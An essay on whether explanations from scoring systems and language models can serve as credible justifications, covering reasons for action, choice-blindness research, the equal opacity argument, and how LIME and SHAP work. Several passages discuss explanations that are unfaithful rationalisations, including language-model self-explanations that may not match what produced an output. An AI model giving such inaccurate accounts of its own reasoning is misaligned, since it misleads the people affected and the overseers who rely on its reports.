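# Whether machine explanations can count as credible justifications

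## What makes a stated reason a credible justification?

To justify a decision is to show that good reasons support it. Courts, hospitals, employers and lenders have long had to justify their decisions, and many now leave part of the deciding to computers. Some use scoring systems, which turn facts about a person into a number. Others use language models, which produce text and can write out reasons for their own answers. In either case, the person affected may get a sentence that looks like a justification. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about when to accept it as one. Part of the trouble is that AI researchers have not settled on what "explanation" and "justification" mean, as *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) observes.

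A lender refuses a loan application after a scoring system gives it a low score, and the letter gives only one reason, "your debts are too high." That reason justifies the refusal only if the debts exist and bear on repayment strongly enough to outweigh whatever speaks for the applicant. The applicant will probably expect more. Most people who read such a letter would assume that the debts caused the refusal, that the lender believes this, and that paying the debts down would change the result. These expectations are separate, and the stated reason can meet some and fail others.

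### Normative, motivating and explanatory reasons

Philosophers of action usually begin by separating the reasons that favour an action from the reasons for which someone acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) uses the standard terms "normative" and "motivating" for these. A normative reason is, in T. M. Scanlon's phrase, "a consideration that counts in favour of" doing something, whether or not anyone acts on it. A motivating reason is a consideration in the light of which the agent decided. In the entry's example, a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. That the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for it, and may also be the minister's own reason. But a corrupt minister might introduce the same tax to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The case for the tax would be just as strong, but it would not be why she acted.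 Jonathan Dancy holds that there is a single notion of a reason rather than two kinds, and that we can ask of any reason whether it is a good one and whether it was the agent's.

Explanatory reasons are a wider class that includes any fact that helps to explain why someone acted, even a fact the agent never considered. Othello's motivating reason for killing Desdemona is her supposed infidelity. The infidelity never happened, so many philosophers would say that the fact that Othello believes in it explains the killing, rather than the infidelity itself. His jealousy also explains the killing, though he does not reason from it. No normative reason favours the killing.

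A motivating reason can also make sense from the agent's point of view and still fail to justify the action. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, describe John, who thinks he may have caught a blood-borne disease. He gives blood because he knows that the transfusion service will test it and tell him if he has the disease. He could ask his doctor for a test but cannot be bothered. Donating serves John's purpose, but it is still wrong, because the doctor's test would tell him just as much without putting a stranger at risk. Suppose a friend asks John why he gave blood, and he answers that hospitals are short of it. The shortage is a reason to give blood, but in John's case the risk outweighs it, and it is not why he donated.

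People often have several reasons for doing something but act on only one of them. In a 1963 paper, Donald Davidson argued that only a causal link between the reason and the action can account for the difference, according to the summary in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*. The Stanford entry gives the example of someone who sees two reasons to hoover early in the morning, that there will be no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, but acts on just one. Both considerations are in the person's mind and seem to favour hoovering, so the difference must lie in which one led the person to act. Later philosophers have rejected much of Davidson's theory, especially the idea that reasons are mental states, but their objections do not remove the distinction between having a reason and acting on it.

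It is less clear that a scoring system has motivating reasons at all. On an influential view, an agent who acts for a reason must take it to count in favour of the action, and a formula that deducts points for debt does not do this. Some philosophers use the term more broadly, counting any information that plays the right part in producing an output as the system's reason. Graff (2025) argues against this broader use in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*. Philosophers have mostly understood explanations by reasons in terms of either causes and dispositions or what the decision-maker saw in the decision. Graff finds that neither approach fits black-box models, which are too complex for people to follow, and adds that talk of a model's "reasons" may lead users to rely on it too much.

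I think the loan case can go forward without a verdict on this, because two humbler facts are enough.

The lender's stated reason either matches whatever in the calculation produced the low score or does not. The lender also has motivating reasons of its own, because it is a group of people who chose to refuse everyone below a certain score.

### Explaining, justifying and rationalising

Explaining a lender's refusal means saying how it came about, while justifying it means showing that normative reasons support it. Miller (2017) makes roughly this distinction in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what computer scientists can learn from the social sciences. On his definition, someone who justifies a decision shows why it is good and need not describe the process that led to it. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), which works from legal scholarship, treats explanation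 as part of justification, so a person who justifies a decision names the factors that led to it and then shows that it was right and just. A lender that refused for one reason could justify the refusal by another under Miller's definition, but not under the legal one, which also requires the lender to name the factors that led to the refusal. Miller's narrower definition is more convenient because it leaves open whether a justification must also be a true account of how the decision was made (Babic and colleagues think it need not be).

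Machine-learning researchers also use "justification" in another sense. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports a definition in which an explanation describes how a system arrived at a prediction, while a justification gives people reasons to believe the prediction is correct. Justifying a prediction in this sense does not justify the decision based on it. A lender might have excellent evidence that one in five applicants with such debts will default, and still owe the applicant an argument that this rate is too high.

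An explanation can be complete without justifying anything. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, open procedure for allocating donor organs. It weighs legitimate factors properly, but it also lowers a patient's chance of a fair allocation by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Anyone can see how the procedure works, and seeing this will make them trust it less.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a mortgage applicant, Lucie, whose bank turns her down over a credit score of 550. The bank shows her a diagram of the neural network that produced the score, with ten layers of 128 units and about 150,000 connections. It explains that programmers trained the network on millions of old cases until its scores came close to those of human assessors. It also shows her the calculation for her own file, with some 100,000 numbers going in and 550 coming out. All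 of this is true, but Lucie still cannot tell whether the problem was her income, some late card payments in her early twenties, or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter.

Cappelen and Dever hold that Lucie is entitled to a justifying reason, and they doubt that further study of the network would produce one. They point out that people explain and justify their actions without knowing anything about the wiring of their brains. This is true, but it settles less than they suggest, because the reasons people give may not be the ones that moved them to act. The inner workings might matter a good deal in determining whether they are.

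Even a true and relevant explanation can miss what the applicant wanted to know. Miller reviews research showing that when people ask why something happened, they usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. The refused applicant may wonder why the lender said no instead of yes, why a neighbour with the same debts got a loan, or why the same lender said yes two years ago. "Your debts are too high" may answer the first question but not the second, because the neighbour's debts are the same.

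A rationalisation is a plausible reason produced after a decision that did not rest on it. John's remark about hospitals is one. (Philosophers of action sometimes use the word neutrally, for any account that cites the agent's own reason, but the everyday, less flattering sense is the one that matters for machines.) Rationalisations are hard to spot because the reason given may be a good one. *Explaining Explanations in AI* warns that people can offer a seemingly rational basis for an otherwise unjustifiable decision to discourage the recipient from contesting it. Miller notes a milder temptation, which is that when the aim is to win a user's trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation may work better than the true cause. The applicant who believes a rationalisation about debts may spend two years paying off debts that did not affect the decision.

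### Four tests of a stated reason

The applicant's expectations of the letter can be sorted into four tests: merit, faithfulness, sincerity and answerability. This grouping is provisional and not standard, though each test has its own philosophical history.

A stated reason has merit if it supports the decision. This test is the closest to Scanlon's concern with what counts in favour of an action. But a reason can count in favour of a decision without being enough to justify it. Heavy debt is a pro tanto reason to refuse a loan, meaning that it has some weight but other reasons, such as a secure salary or a house as collateral, may outweigh it. A lender that describes an applicant's debts as "too high", and not just "high", is claiming that the debts settle the matter.

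A reason's merit also depends on the facts, and the lender's file may be wrong. Suppose a credit bureau has confused two people and the applicant owes nothing. Maria Alvarez discusses such cases in the 2017 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, using J. L. Austin's distinction between a justification and an excuse. A host who serves a poisoned cake in innocent ignorance has an excuse, but serving it was still the wrong thing to do. Similarly, the lender may be blameless even though the refusal is unjustified. Perspectivists disagree. They hold that what people have reason to do depends partly on what they know or believe, so the lender did have a normative reason to refuse. The first view is more useful to an applicant who wants the error corrected, because it counts the refusal itself as unjustified.

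A stated reason is faithful if it describes what produced the decision. This test derives from Davidson's causal link, but it also covers deciders without motives. It can therefore apply to the low score, which may have been produced only by a fact about a calculation, as well as to John's decision, which was produced by a motivating reason. One way to check faithfulness is a counterfactual test, which changes a factor in the input to see whether the output changes as the explanation implies. If the lender halves the debts on the form, reruns the system and gets the same score, that is evidence that the line about debts is unfaithful.

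The check can be subtler than that. Miller summarises a formal definition of causation by Halpern and Pearl, which comes informally to three conditions. A set of facts is an actual cause of an event if:

- the facts and the event both obtained;
- the event would not have occurred had those facts been different in some way;
- the set contains nothing irrelevant.

Suppose that neither halving the debts nor doubling the income would reverse the refusal on its own, but doing both would. On this informal definition, the cause is the combination of high debts and low income, and the lender gave only one of these in its letter.

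A stated reason is sincere if the giver believes it. Jürgen Habermas, the German social theorist, held that people who speak in order to reach an understanding make three claims at once: that what they say is true, that it is right by shared norms, and that they mean it. Argument can support the first two claims, but speakers can show that they mean what they say only by how they later behave. *Explaining Explanations in AI* notes a resemblance between Habermas's ethics of discourse and accounts that treat explanation as a kind of argument between two parties. Bernard Williams, in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), paired sincerity with accuracy, the care people take to get their beliefs right. In the loan example, a clerk who signs the letter and believes every word of it is sincere, but may not have been careful in Williams's sense, because the clerk may never have tried to find out what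 the score depends on. If software fills in the reason from a template, there may be nobody who believes or disbelieves it.

Answerability concerns whether the applicant can later question the giver about the reason, hold the giver to it, and see the giver sanctioned for breaking with it. This idea comes mainly from Robert Brandom's philosophy of language, which treats an assertion as a commitment that the speaker must defend when challenged. The legal scholar Schauer, quoted in *The Case Against Explainability*, makes the related point that people who give a reason for a particular decision typically supply a rule or principle broader than the decision. A lender that cites debts to one applicant has therefore indicated something about how it will treat the next applicant with the same debts, and this one if the debts come down.

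In the loan case, a stated reason can pass some of the tests and fail others. If the score depended on the applicant's postcode, and the debts, though ruinous, made no difference, then citing the debts has merit but is unfaithful. If the lender accurately writes that the applicant follows too many fans of French film, the reason is faithful, but it has no merit unless someone can show that taste in films bears on repayment (and perhaps not even then). A manager who believes that the score depends on postcodes, and writes "debts" to hide it, is insincere even if the manager has misunderstood the system and the debts were the cause. Finally, a reason can have merit and be faithful and sincere when the lender sends it, but still fail on answerability. Suppose the applicant clears the debts and applies again, but the lender has since replaced its scoring system, refuses on some new ground, and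 will not discuss the earlier letter.

A justification is credible if its audience has good grounds to accept it as what the giver claims it is, so the relevant tests depend partly on that claim. A lender that writes "we refused you because your debts are too high" claims to report a cause, so its justification fails if it is unfaithful, meaning that the debts did not cause the refusal. The lender could in principle write instead that debts of this size warrant a refusal, whatever produced the score. That justification would have to be judged on its merit, though it is hard to imagine many lenders offering it. Credibility also requires evidence. The applicant can judge the merit of the stated reason with a few bank statements, but judging its faithfulness requires access to the system or trust in someone who has access.

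### The kinds of machine explanation

Several quite different things go by the name of a machine's explanation:

- A designer's rationale is the account that a system's makers give of what they built it to do and why they built it that way.
- A feature attribution is a post hoc explanation, one that a separate method computes after the output, and it gives each input factor a share of the credit for that output.
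- A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer.
- A self-explanation is a language model's own account of why it gave an output.
- A reading of internal activity is a researcher's translation into words of what goes on inside a model while it computes.

Explanations of a system's decision do not all answer the same "why" question. Miller describes Daniel Dennett's distinction between "how come?" and "what for?". Physics and chemistry explain how come planets are spherical, but their shape has no purpose, whereas ball bearings are spherical because their designers wanted them to roll. A designer's rationale for a system likewise answers "what for?", and it may be an honest account of what the makers wanted while revealing little about how the system treated one applicant. Feature attributions and readings of internal activity are attempts to answer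 "how come?".

Chains of thought and self-explanations are harder to classify, because a language model can produce sentences of either sort on request. They also change whose sincerity is in question. For a rationale or an attribution, the relevant beliefs are those of the people who wrote it or put it in the letter. When a language model generates "I refused this application because the debts are too high", the model appears to be the speaker, and whether it has a belief for the sentence to match is an open question.

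## Are the reasons people give any more reliable?

A loan officer who turns down an applicant can give a reason, and most applicants would assume that this reason led to the decision. Since the 1970s, psychologists have collected cases in which such explanations are wrong. Several philosophers conclude that a machine with unfaithful explanations may be no worse than the person it replaces, and that it is unfair to hold the machine to a higher standard. Lawyers have heard this argument too. Cox (2026) notes in *Hardwiring Hercules* that supporters of automated decisions often answer objections by saying that the human mind is also a black box.

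### Experiments on stated reasons

Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In their best-known study, they asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but they explained their choices by talking about the fabric and never mentioned position. Nearly all of them denied that position could have affected their choice.

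In another experiment, people who had memorised the words "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a brand of detergent. They explained that Tide was well known, or that they liked the box. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour by naming a plausible cause, roughly as an onlooker would. On this view, a loan officer who cites debts may well be right, but only because debts usually lead to a refusal.

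The review has weak spots. One of its examples, in which people who had taken a dummy pill tolerated stronger electric shocks but did not credit the pill, rests on unpublished data that the review describes in a few lines. Critics also complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report. The critics reanalysed a related study by Nisbett and Bellows and found clear evidence that participants did have access to what had influenced them. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, called the legacy of the 1977 article mixed, because it was perhaps the most cited article in the recent history of consciousness studies but no research programme was continuing its work.

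A more philosophical objection is that sceptics have misread the stocking study. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that they have not identified what introspection is supposed to be about. One way to develop this objection is to use the distinction between motivating and explanatory reasons. A shopper may really have picked the last pair because it seemed softer, and it may have seemed softer because of its position. "It was softer" would then be a true report of the shopper's motivating reason, even though the softness was an illusion. The position would be only an explanatory reason, like Othello's jealousy. Similarly, a loan officer might honestly consider an applicant's debts but give them more weight because the applicant is badly dressed.

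Choice blindness is harder to account for in this way. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face that the participant had just rejected, and then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants spotted about 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and at most about a quarter when the count includes people who said afterwards that they had suspected something. When they missed a swap, they usually explained a choice they had not made. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, but the woman he had chosen was not wearing any.

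These participants seem to have been sincere. According to the British Psychological Society's Research Digest, their accounts resembled accounts of real choices in detail, confidence and emotional engagement, and later interviews suggested that they had not just been too polite to object. Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom got a similar result with abstract patterns as well as faces, and found that people often remembered the swapped picture as their own choice. Other researchers have tried the method on more important decisions, including pension choices in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*.

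The swaps matter because researchers can seldom check a person's account of a choice against anything else. As *Choice Blindness summary* (2011) puts it, they let experimenters "get between" a decision and its outcome. They show that people can give a fluent, sincere reason that played no part in their choice. But the share of swaps that people miss does not measure how often their everyday reasons are false, because nobody is switching the photographs in ordinary life.

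The most dramatic cases come from patients whose surgeons have cut the connections between the two halves of the brain, often to control seizures. In an example described by Buckner (2021), an experimenter shows the instruction "get up and walk" to the right hemisphere alone, and the patient gets up. The left hemisphere, which handles most language, has not seen the instruction, but when asked for a reason, the patient readily gives one, such as wanting to fetch a Coke from the kitchen. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means inventing an explanation without intending to deceive. Such patients are rare, and their left hemispheres lack information that an intact brain would share. The cases show how readily people invent reasons when they don't know why they acted, but not how often people with intact brains lack that knowledge.

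### The equal opacity argument

John Zerilli and three colleagues drew on research of this kind in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), and Buckner argues along similar lines. Their reasoning, which Uwe Peters calls the equal opacity argument, comes to this:

1. The reasons that people give for their decisions are often rationalisations.
2. We accept those reasons as good enough, even from people who make important decisions.
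3. Machines can give reasons that are at least as good.
4. So it is a double standard to demand more of machines.

Besides laboratory studies, Zerilli and colleagues quote a researcher who says that a well-dressed young applicant has a better chance with a human credit checker than an unshaven one. They also point out that a judge who has already settled on a fair outcome may search the precedents for one that supports it. Even a judge who states how much weight each factor received cannot say how the brain arrived at those weights.

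Buckner argues that we confuse explaining a decision with justifying it because we assume that people who justify their behaviour can see what caused it. Machines, too, can produce pleasing justifications that don't reflect what caused their behaviour. In one experiment that Buckner describes, Ehsan and colleagues recorded people's reasons for their moves in the video game Frogger and trained a program to attach similar reasons to a machine's moves. The program's reasons had no direct link to what had produced the moves, but users preferred them to more accurate accounts.

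The experiments support the claim that people often rationalise, but not a precise estimate of how often. Peters objects that Zerilli and colleagues infer from people's frequent mistakes about their motives that human decisions are never more transparent than a machine's. Someone who is wrong about their motives for a third of their decisions is frequently mistaken, but is still much more reliable than a system whose explanations are mostly wrong. Nobody knows the real proportions. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, concedes that it may be impossible to measure how faithfully people's stated reasons reflect their motives, although he sees no basis for thinking that machines would do worse.

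There is better evidence that we accept human reasons, or even do without them. Bonezzi (2022) observes that judges, recruiters and physicians regularly make decisions without explaining them, and reports three experiments suggesting that people demand less transparency from humans than from algorithms. But this finding only concerns what people tolerate. It would be just as consistent to demand more transparency from judges and recruiters as to demand less from algorithms. People may also accept less transparency from humans because of something humans have and machines lack, in which case the different treatment is not a double standard.

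Zerilli and colleagues' position is more moderate than their argument might suggest. They favour a right to an explanation of automated decisions, and they would allow a stricter standard for machines that became much more accurate and less biased than people. They mainly object to the demand to inspect a system's inner workings, which nobody makes of a loan officer.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that machines may be as transparent as people but argues that we should still ask more of them because of what their opacity might hide. Human opacity, in Hill's view, is stable, much the same from person to person, and relatively safe. However obscure people's motives are, nobody will decide to turn the universe into paper clips, a standard example of how an AI might carry out an instruction disastrously. Similarly, Hill expects people to go on being racist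 in predictable ways, but thinks a machine may find new ways to discriminate and to hide it.

"Safe" is too strong a word for human decision-making, but Hill's point about familiarity is a good one. An auditor who suspects that loan officers favour the well dressed knows what to look for. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* makes the related argument that our knowledge of social norms lets us understand human decisions from the outside, even when the people making them cannot explain them. But neither argument shows that the officer's stated reason is faithful. For that, we need to look at what people do after they give a reason.

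### Stating a reason as a commitment

Peters (2022) argues in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that the comparison with machines leaves out part of what people do when they explain themselves. Someone who says "I believe this bridge is safe" describes a state of mind, but also takes on the role of someone who believes it. Others will expect the speaker to say the same thing tomorrow and to object if someone calls the bridge dangerous. They may criticise a speaker who does neither. Philosophers call this mindshaping, because what people say about their minds helps to shape those minds.

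Peters applies this to reasons with the example of a recruiter who rejects an applicant and says that the CV shows too little relevant experience. Soon afterwards, with no new evidence, the recruiter makes other decisions that conflict with this reason. Colleagues would complain that the recruiter was being inconsistent, rather than just conclude that experience sometimes matters to the recruiter and sometimes does not. Peters argues that this complaint would be hard to explain if giving a reason involved no commitment.

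People can see this sort of criticism coming, so they have a motive to live up to the reasons they give, which tends to make those reasons true of their later decisions. Suppose the recruiter was really put off by the applicant's accent. The remark about experience is then unfaithful to that decision. But if the recruiter now makes a point of checking experience, the remark may become a fair description of how they decide later cases, because the commitment has become one of the causes of those decisions.

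Participants in choice blindness experiments defended the opposite of what they had chosen, which looks like a counterexample. Peters replies that the original experiment did not test for this kind of commitment. Participants had given no reasons for their first choice, so they were not going back on any, and the experimenters measured whether they noticed the swap rather than how they behaved afterwards.

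Two follow-up studies looked at later behaviour. In one, participants chose between the same pairs of faces again, and those whose choices had been switched kept selecting the face they had defended, not the one they had originally picked. In the other, Strandberg and colleagues asked people to rate a policy statement, then misled some of them into thinking they had endorsed the opposite claim. Many did not notice and gave reasons for a view they had not expressed. The change in attitude was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for it.

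Peters also argues that people understand their own dispositions fairly well, since they seldom accuse one another of acting against their stated reasons. If people were routinely wrong about what moves them, they would often fail to live up to the reasons they give, and such accusations would be common.

Post hoc explanations of a black-box model involve no such commitment, because they have no effect on the model. Peters imagines a model that predicts reoffending mainly from ethnicity. Because age and ethnicity are correlated in the records, the explanation system reports that the model relies on age. That report will often predict the model's output correctly, but it is false and will stay false until a programmer finds the mistake. A person who had wrongly cited age could make the explanation true by starting to rely on age. Engineers could in principle force the model to follow its explanations,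 but they would then have little use for the model, because the explanations would already contain the rule.

According to Peters, even a hunch can be based on careful reasoning. Medical training turns such reasoning into habit, so an experienced doctor may be sure of a diagnosis after forgetting the reasons for it. Peters acknowledges that prejudices become habits in the same way. When a doctor explains a prescription by saying that the patient is sneezing and has a headache, patients accept this partly because they expect the doctor to keep treating those symptoms as grounds for the prescription. A machine that produces the same sentence may get the same trust without being committed to treating the symptoms that way. Peters is writing about explanation programs that are separate from the model, and a language model that states its own reasons might be a different case.

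### How far the commitment goes

Peters's evidence does not settle how often people live up to the reasons they state. In the follow-up studies that Peters cites, people kept to their choices and attitudes, but this does not show that they kept to their reasons. The man who praised the earrings might well pick the same woman again. But if his stated reason now governed his choices, he should start to favour earrings on other women too, and the studies did not test this. Memory could also explain some of the persistence, because people often come to remember the swapped picture as the one they chose. Strandberg's result is the more helpful of the two, since the change lasted best in those who had given reasons.

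The scarcity of complaints is weak evidence, because few people are in a position to complain. A rejected applicant usually sees one decision, and colleagues rarely compare a recruiter's rejections. Peters claims only that human reasons are sometimes more reliable than a machine's, particularly in fields such as medicine and law where others are checking, and that weakness of will can still make them less reliable. In 2022, Peters knew of no study that had compared how well the two kinds of explanation predict later decisions.

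A commitment can also leave the original cause in place. The recruiter who dislikes an accent, and has told everyone that experience is what counts, might read the CVs of applicants with that accent more strictly. Every rejection would fit the stated reason. Experience would now affect the decisions, but so would the accent, and nobody could detect the accent's influence from a single file.

The applicant whom the recruiter has already rejected gains the least. Peters accepts that a commitment cannot change the cause of a past decision. If the recruiter rejected the applicant because of their accent, the explanation about experience was unfaithful when the recruiter gave it, and it remains so even if the recruiter later rejects other people for inexperience. But the applicant can still hold the recruiter to that explanation by applying again after two years of relevant work. The recruiter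 must then either count the experience or openly break with the earlier explanation. Peters's reply therefore does more to show that people can be held to the reasons they give than to show that those reasons are faithful.

### Institutions that check human reasoners

The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure has a separate reply that does not depend on individuals keeping their word. Maclure thinks it is a mistake to compare one human mind with one neural network, because this ignores the social and institutional side of human reasoning. As Peters summarises the argument, judicial norms, social checks and similar arrangements may make up for individuals' cognitive limitations. A judge may not understand her own motives well, but she has to give reasons that the losing side can attack and a higher court can reject. Peters agrees that institutions matter, but thinks Maclure concedes too much by accepting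 that people without this support are as opaque as machines.

Zerilli and colleagues doubt that the checks are as good as they look. Appeals are limited, and higher courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible. Research on prejudicial publicity suggests that it affects judges and jurors in similar ways. Groups can also be easy to satisfy. In a well-known study by Langer and colleagues, people were more willing to let a stranger jump the queue for a photocopier if the stranger gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies". The study is weaker evidence than it seems, because the empty reason helped only when the stranger had little to copy.

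A greater difficulty is that institutions mostly test merit. An appeal court asks whether the judge's reasons support the ruling, and a good rationalisation would pass. A reviewer can get evidence about faithfulness by comparing many decisions. If an employer keeps citing inexperience when rejecting applicants but hires equally inexperienced people from one particular background, inexperience is probably not the real reason. A reviewer can compare a scoring system's decisions in the same way, and may find it easier because they can also run counterfactual tests on old cases. So Maclure's reply gives us grounds to distrust any unchecked decision-maker, human or machine. Maclure wants the law to require organisations that automate decisions to show that they can explain and justify them, and thinks institutional remedies are often more trustworthy than technical ones.

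### The standard for machines

The equal opacity argument is right that people do not give full and accurate accounts of their own workings, and that it would be unfair to demand one from a machine on the grounds that they do. Peters (2024) does not demand one either, arguing in *Living with Uncertainty* that full transparency may be too much to require before trusting AI in science, where even human researchers can never be certain of their conclusions.

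But we expect more than a plausible explanation from people who hold office. They have to give a reason that can survive a challenge and then apply it to the next case, and someone should be able to notice if they don't. *Explainability Through Systematicity* adds that explanations should be coherent across cases, and warns against an "endlessly inventive AI" that offers new principles to anyone who dislikes the old ones.

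The lender whose letter cites debts should therefore keep to that reason in later cases, and someone at the lender should have to explain any departure from it. When a loan officer makes the decisions, the lender can rely partly on the officer's wish to appear consistent. A scoring system has no such wish, so the lender has to test whether the system's decisions follow the reasons in the letters.

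## Does a list of important factors state a model's reasons?

To test the reasons in its letters, a lender first has to get them from its scoring system. An employee can read the reasons off a short formula but not off a large neural network, where the usual substitute is a feature attribution. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes post hoc methods that explain one decision at a time as the most prominent way to get an explanation. The best known are LIME and SHAP. Either can produce a short list such as "income −12.5, debts −17.5", which a clerk or a template can turn into "your debts are too high."

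### How LIME works

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any model. It relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply near a single case, much as a short stretch of a curve is nearly straight.

To explain one output, the software goes through five steps:

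1. It describes the case as a set of simple components that can be on or off, such as whether each word appears in a text.
2. It makes many altered copies of the case by switching components off at random.
3. It runs the original model on every copy and records the outputs.
4. It gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the original case.
5. It fits a linear formula to the weighted results, using only a handful of components.

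The numbers in that formula are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as a search for the best simple model:

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model, x is the case, and G is a family of simple models such as linear formulas. L measures how badly g matches f near x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. For linear formulas, L adds up the squared errors over the altered copies:

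L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², where πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Each z is an altered copy, z′ is its on-or-off description, and D is its distance from the original. The user chooses σ, which sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance. g scores well if its outputs match f's near the original, whether or not it reaches them in the same way.

LIME has found real faults in models. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it correctly classified 94 per cent of messages it had not seen. LIME showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. The word has nothing to do with atheism, so the classifier's accuracy was a poor guide to how well it would classify messages from other sources.

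In their best-known test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier by training it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After the students saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, only three still trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow. The test is good evidence that LIME can expose a crude fault. But Ribeiro and colleagues could tell that LIME was right because they had planted the fault themselves, and a lender has no known fault to check an explanation against.

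### How SHAP divides the credit

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) based SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it. Babic and colleagues illustrate the rule with a shared taxi. If Alice books, the ride costs 10 dollars, and adding Bob costs another 10. Bob has a worse rating with the taxi company, so if he books, the ride costs 15 dollars, and adding Alice costs another 5. The rule averages each person's added cost over the two orders, so Alice should pay 7.50 dollars and Bob 12.50.

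SHAP applies this rule to the factors in a file. Let v(S) be the score that the model would give on average if only the factors in the set S were known. The share of factor i is then:

φᵢ = Σ [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of factors that excludes i, where s is the number of factors in S and n is the total number of factors. The factorial term is the proportion of all orderings in which exactly the factors in S come before i. So φᵢ is the average change in the expected score, over all orderings, when i becomes known.

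Suppose the lender's model uses only income and debt. The expected score is 60 with nothing known about the applicant, 50 with only income known, 45 with only debt known, and 30 with both known.

| Order | Change from income | Change from debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first, then debt | 60 to 50: −10 | 50 to 30: −20 |
| Debt first, then income | 45 to 30: −15 | 60 to 45: −15 |
| Average | −12.5 | −17.5 |

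The two shares add up to −30, the difference between the applicant's score of 30 and the average of 60. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the credit has three desirable properties: the shares add up to the output, a missing factor gets nothing, and a factor's share never falls when the model changes so that the factor contributes more. This makes SHAP a principled way to divide the credit, but the shares may still not answer the applicant's questions.

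The figure of −17.5 means that learning the applicant's debt lowers the expected score by 17.5 points, averaged over the two orders and relative to a particular comparison group. If the lender compared the applicant with successful borrowers, whose average score might be 75, there would be 45 points to explain instead of 30. The figure also appears in neither row of the calculation. Income alone lowers the expected score by 10 points and debt alone by 15, and knowing both lowers it by another 5. SHAP splits those 5 points equally between the two factors, so the list doesn't show that low income and high debt together lower the score by more than the sum of their separate effects.

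The calculation does not include the lender's cut-off either, so the list does not show that the debts made the difference between approval and refusal. Nor does it show whether debts of that size should count so heavily. An applicant could easily misread "debts −17.5" as a promise that clearing the debts would raise the score by 17.5 points. Jessica Hullman, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, notes that people who rely on SHAP often misunderstand it. She argues that anyone who proposes an explanation method should specify which decision it is meant to support.

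### Why the next applicant gets a different list

Babic and colleagues imagine a lender that refuses Steve a loan and uses LIME to explain why. The formula that fits Steve's case will not fit Stacey's, because a straight line that touches a curve at one point cannot follow it everywhere. They conclude that LIME only rationalises the decision about Steve.

The charge of rationalisation is partly fair. Suppose that a lender's credit score falls steeply as debts rise to £50,000 and then levels off, and that Steve owes £45,000 while Stacey owes £90,000. Near Steve's case, small changes in debt make a large difference to the score, so LIME puts debt at the top of his list. This may be true of Steve, and if so it is not a rationalisation. Near Stacey's case, small changes in debt make no difference, so debt hardly appears on her list, although she owes twice as much. But someone who tells Steve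 that his debts are too high seems to be applying a rule about debts, which the lender cannot get from LIME.

Ribeiro and colleagues claimed only that LIME is accurate near the case being explained. They warned that if a model curves sharply even there, there may be no faithful linear explanation. LIME can measure how well its formula fits the altered copies, and a lender could print that figure in the letter.

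SHAP would give Stacey a different answer from LIME. It compares her with the average applicant, who owes much less, so it attributes much of the result to her debts. The two answers are compatible, because LIME describes what small changes would do and SHAP describes how she differs from other people. But the letter has room for only one main reason, and the lender's choice of software may determine whether that is her debts or her income. Günther and colleagues review research showing that different methods often give widely different results, which also depend on the settings. A model's owner can also deliberately supply a misleading explanation, which outsiders may find hard to detect.

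### When different models share an explanation

Many people use attributions to predict how changing the input would change the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this can fail badly. Their theorem covers methods that, like SHAP, are complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the factors add up to the difference between the output and a baseline. It is linear if, when a model just adds up a separate effect for each factor, each factor gets the share it would have had alone.

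Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as someone conducting a statistical test. The user sees the attributions and has to decide, for example, whether a small rise in some factor would raise or lower the output. If the model could be any member of a moderately rich class, such as ordinary neural networks, no way of reading the attributions guarantees better results than random guessing.

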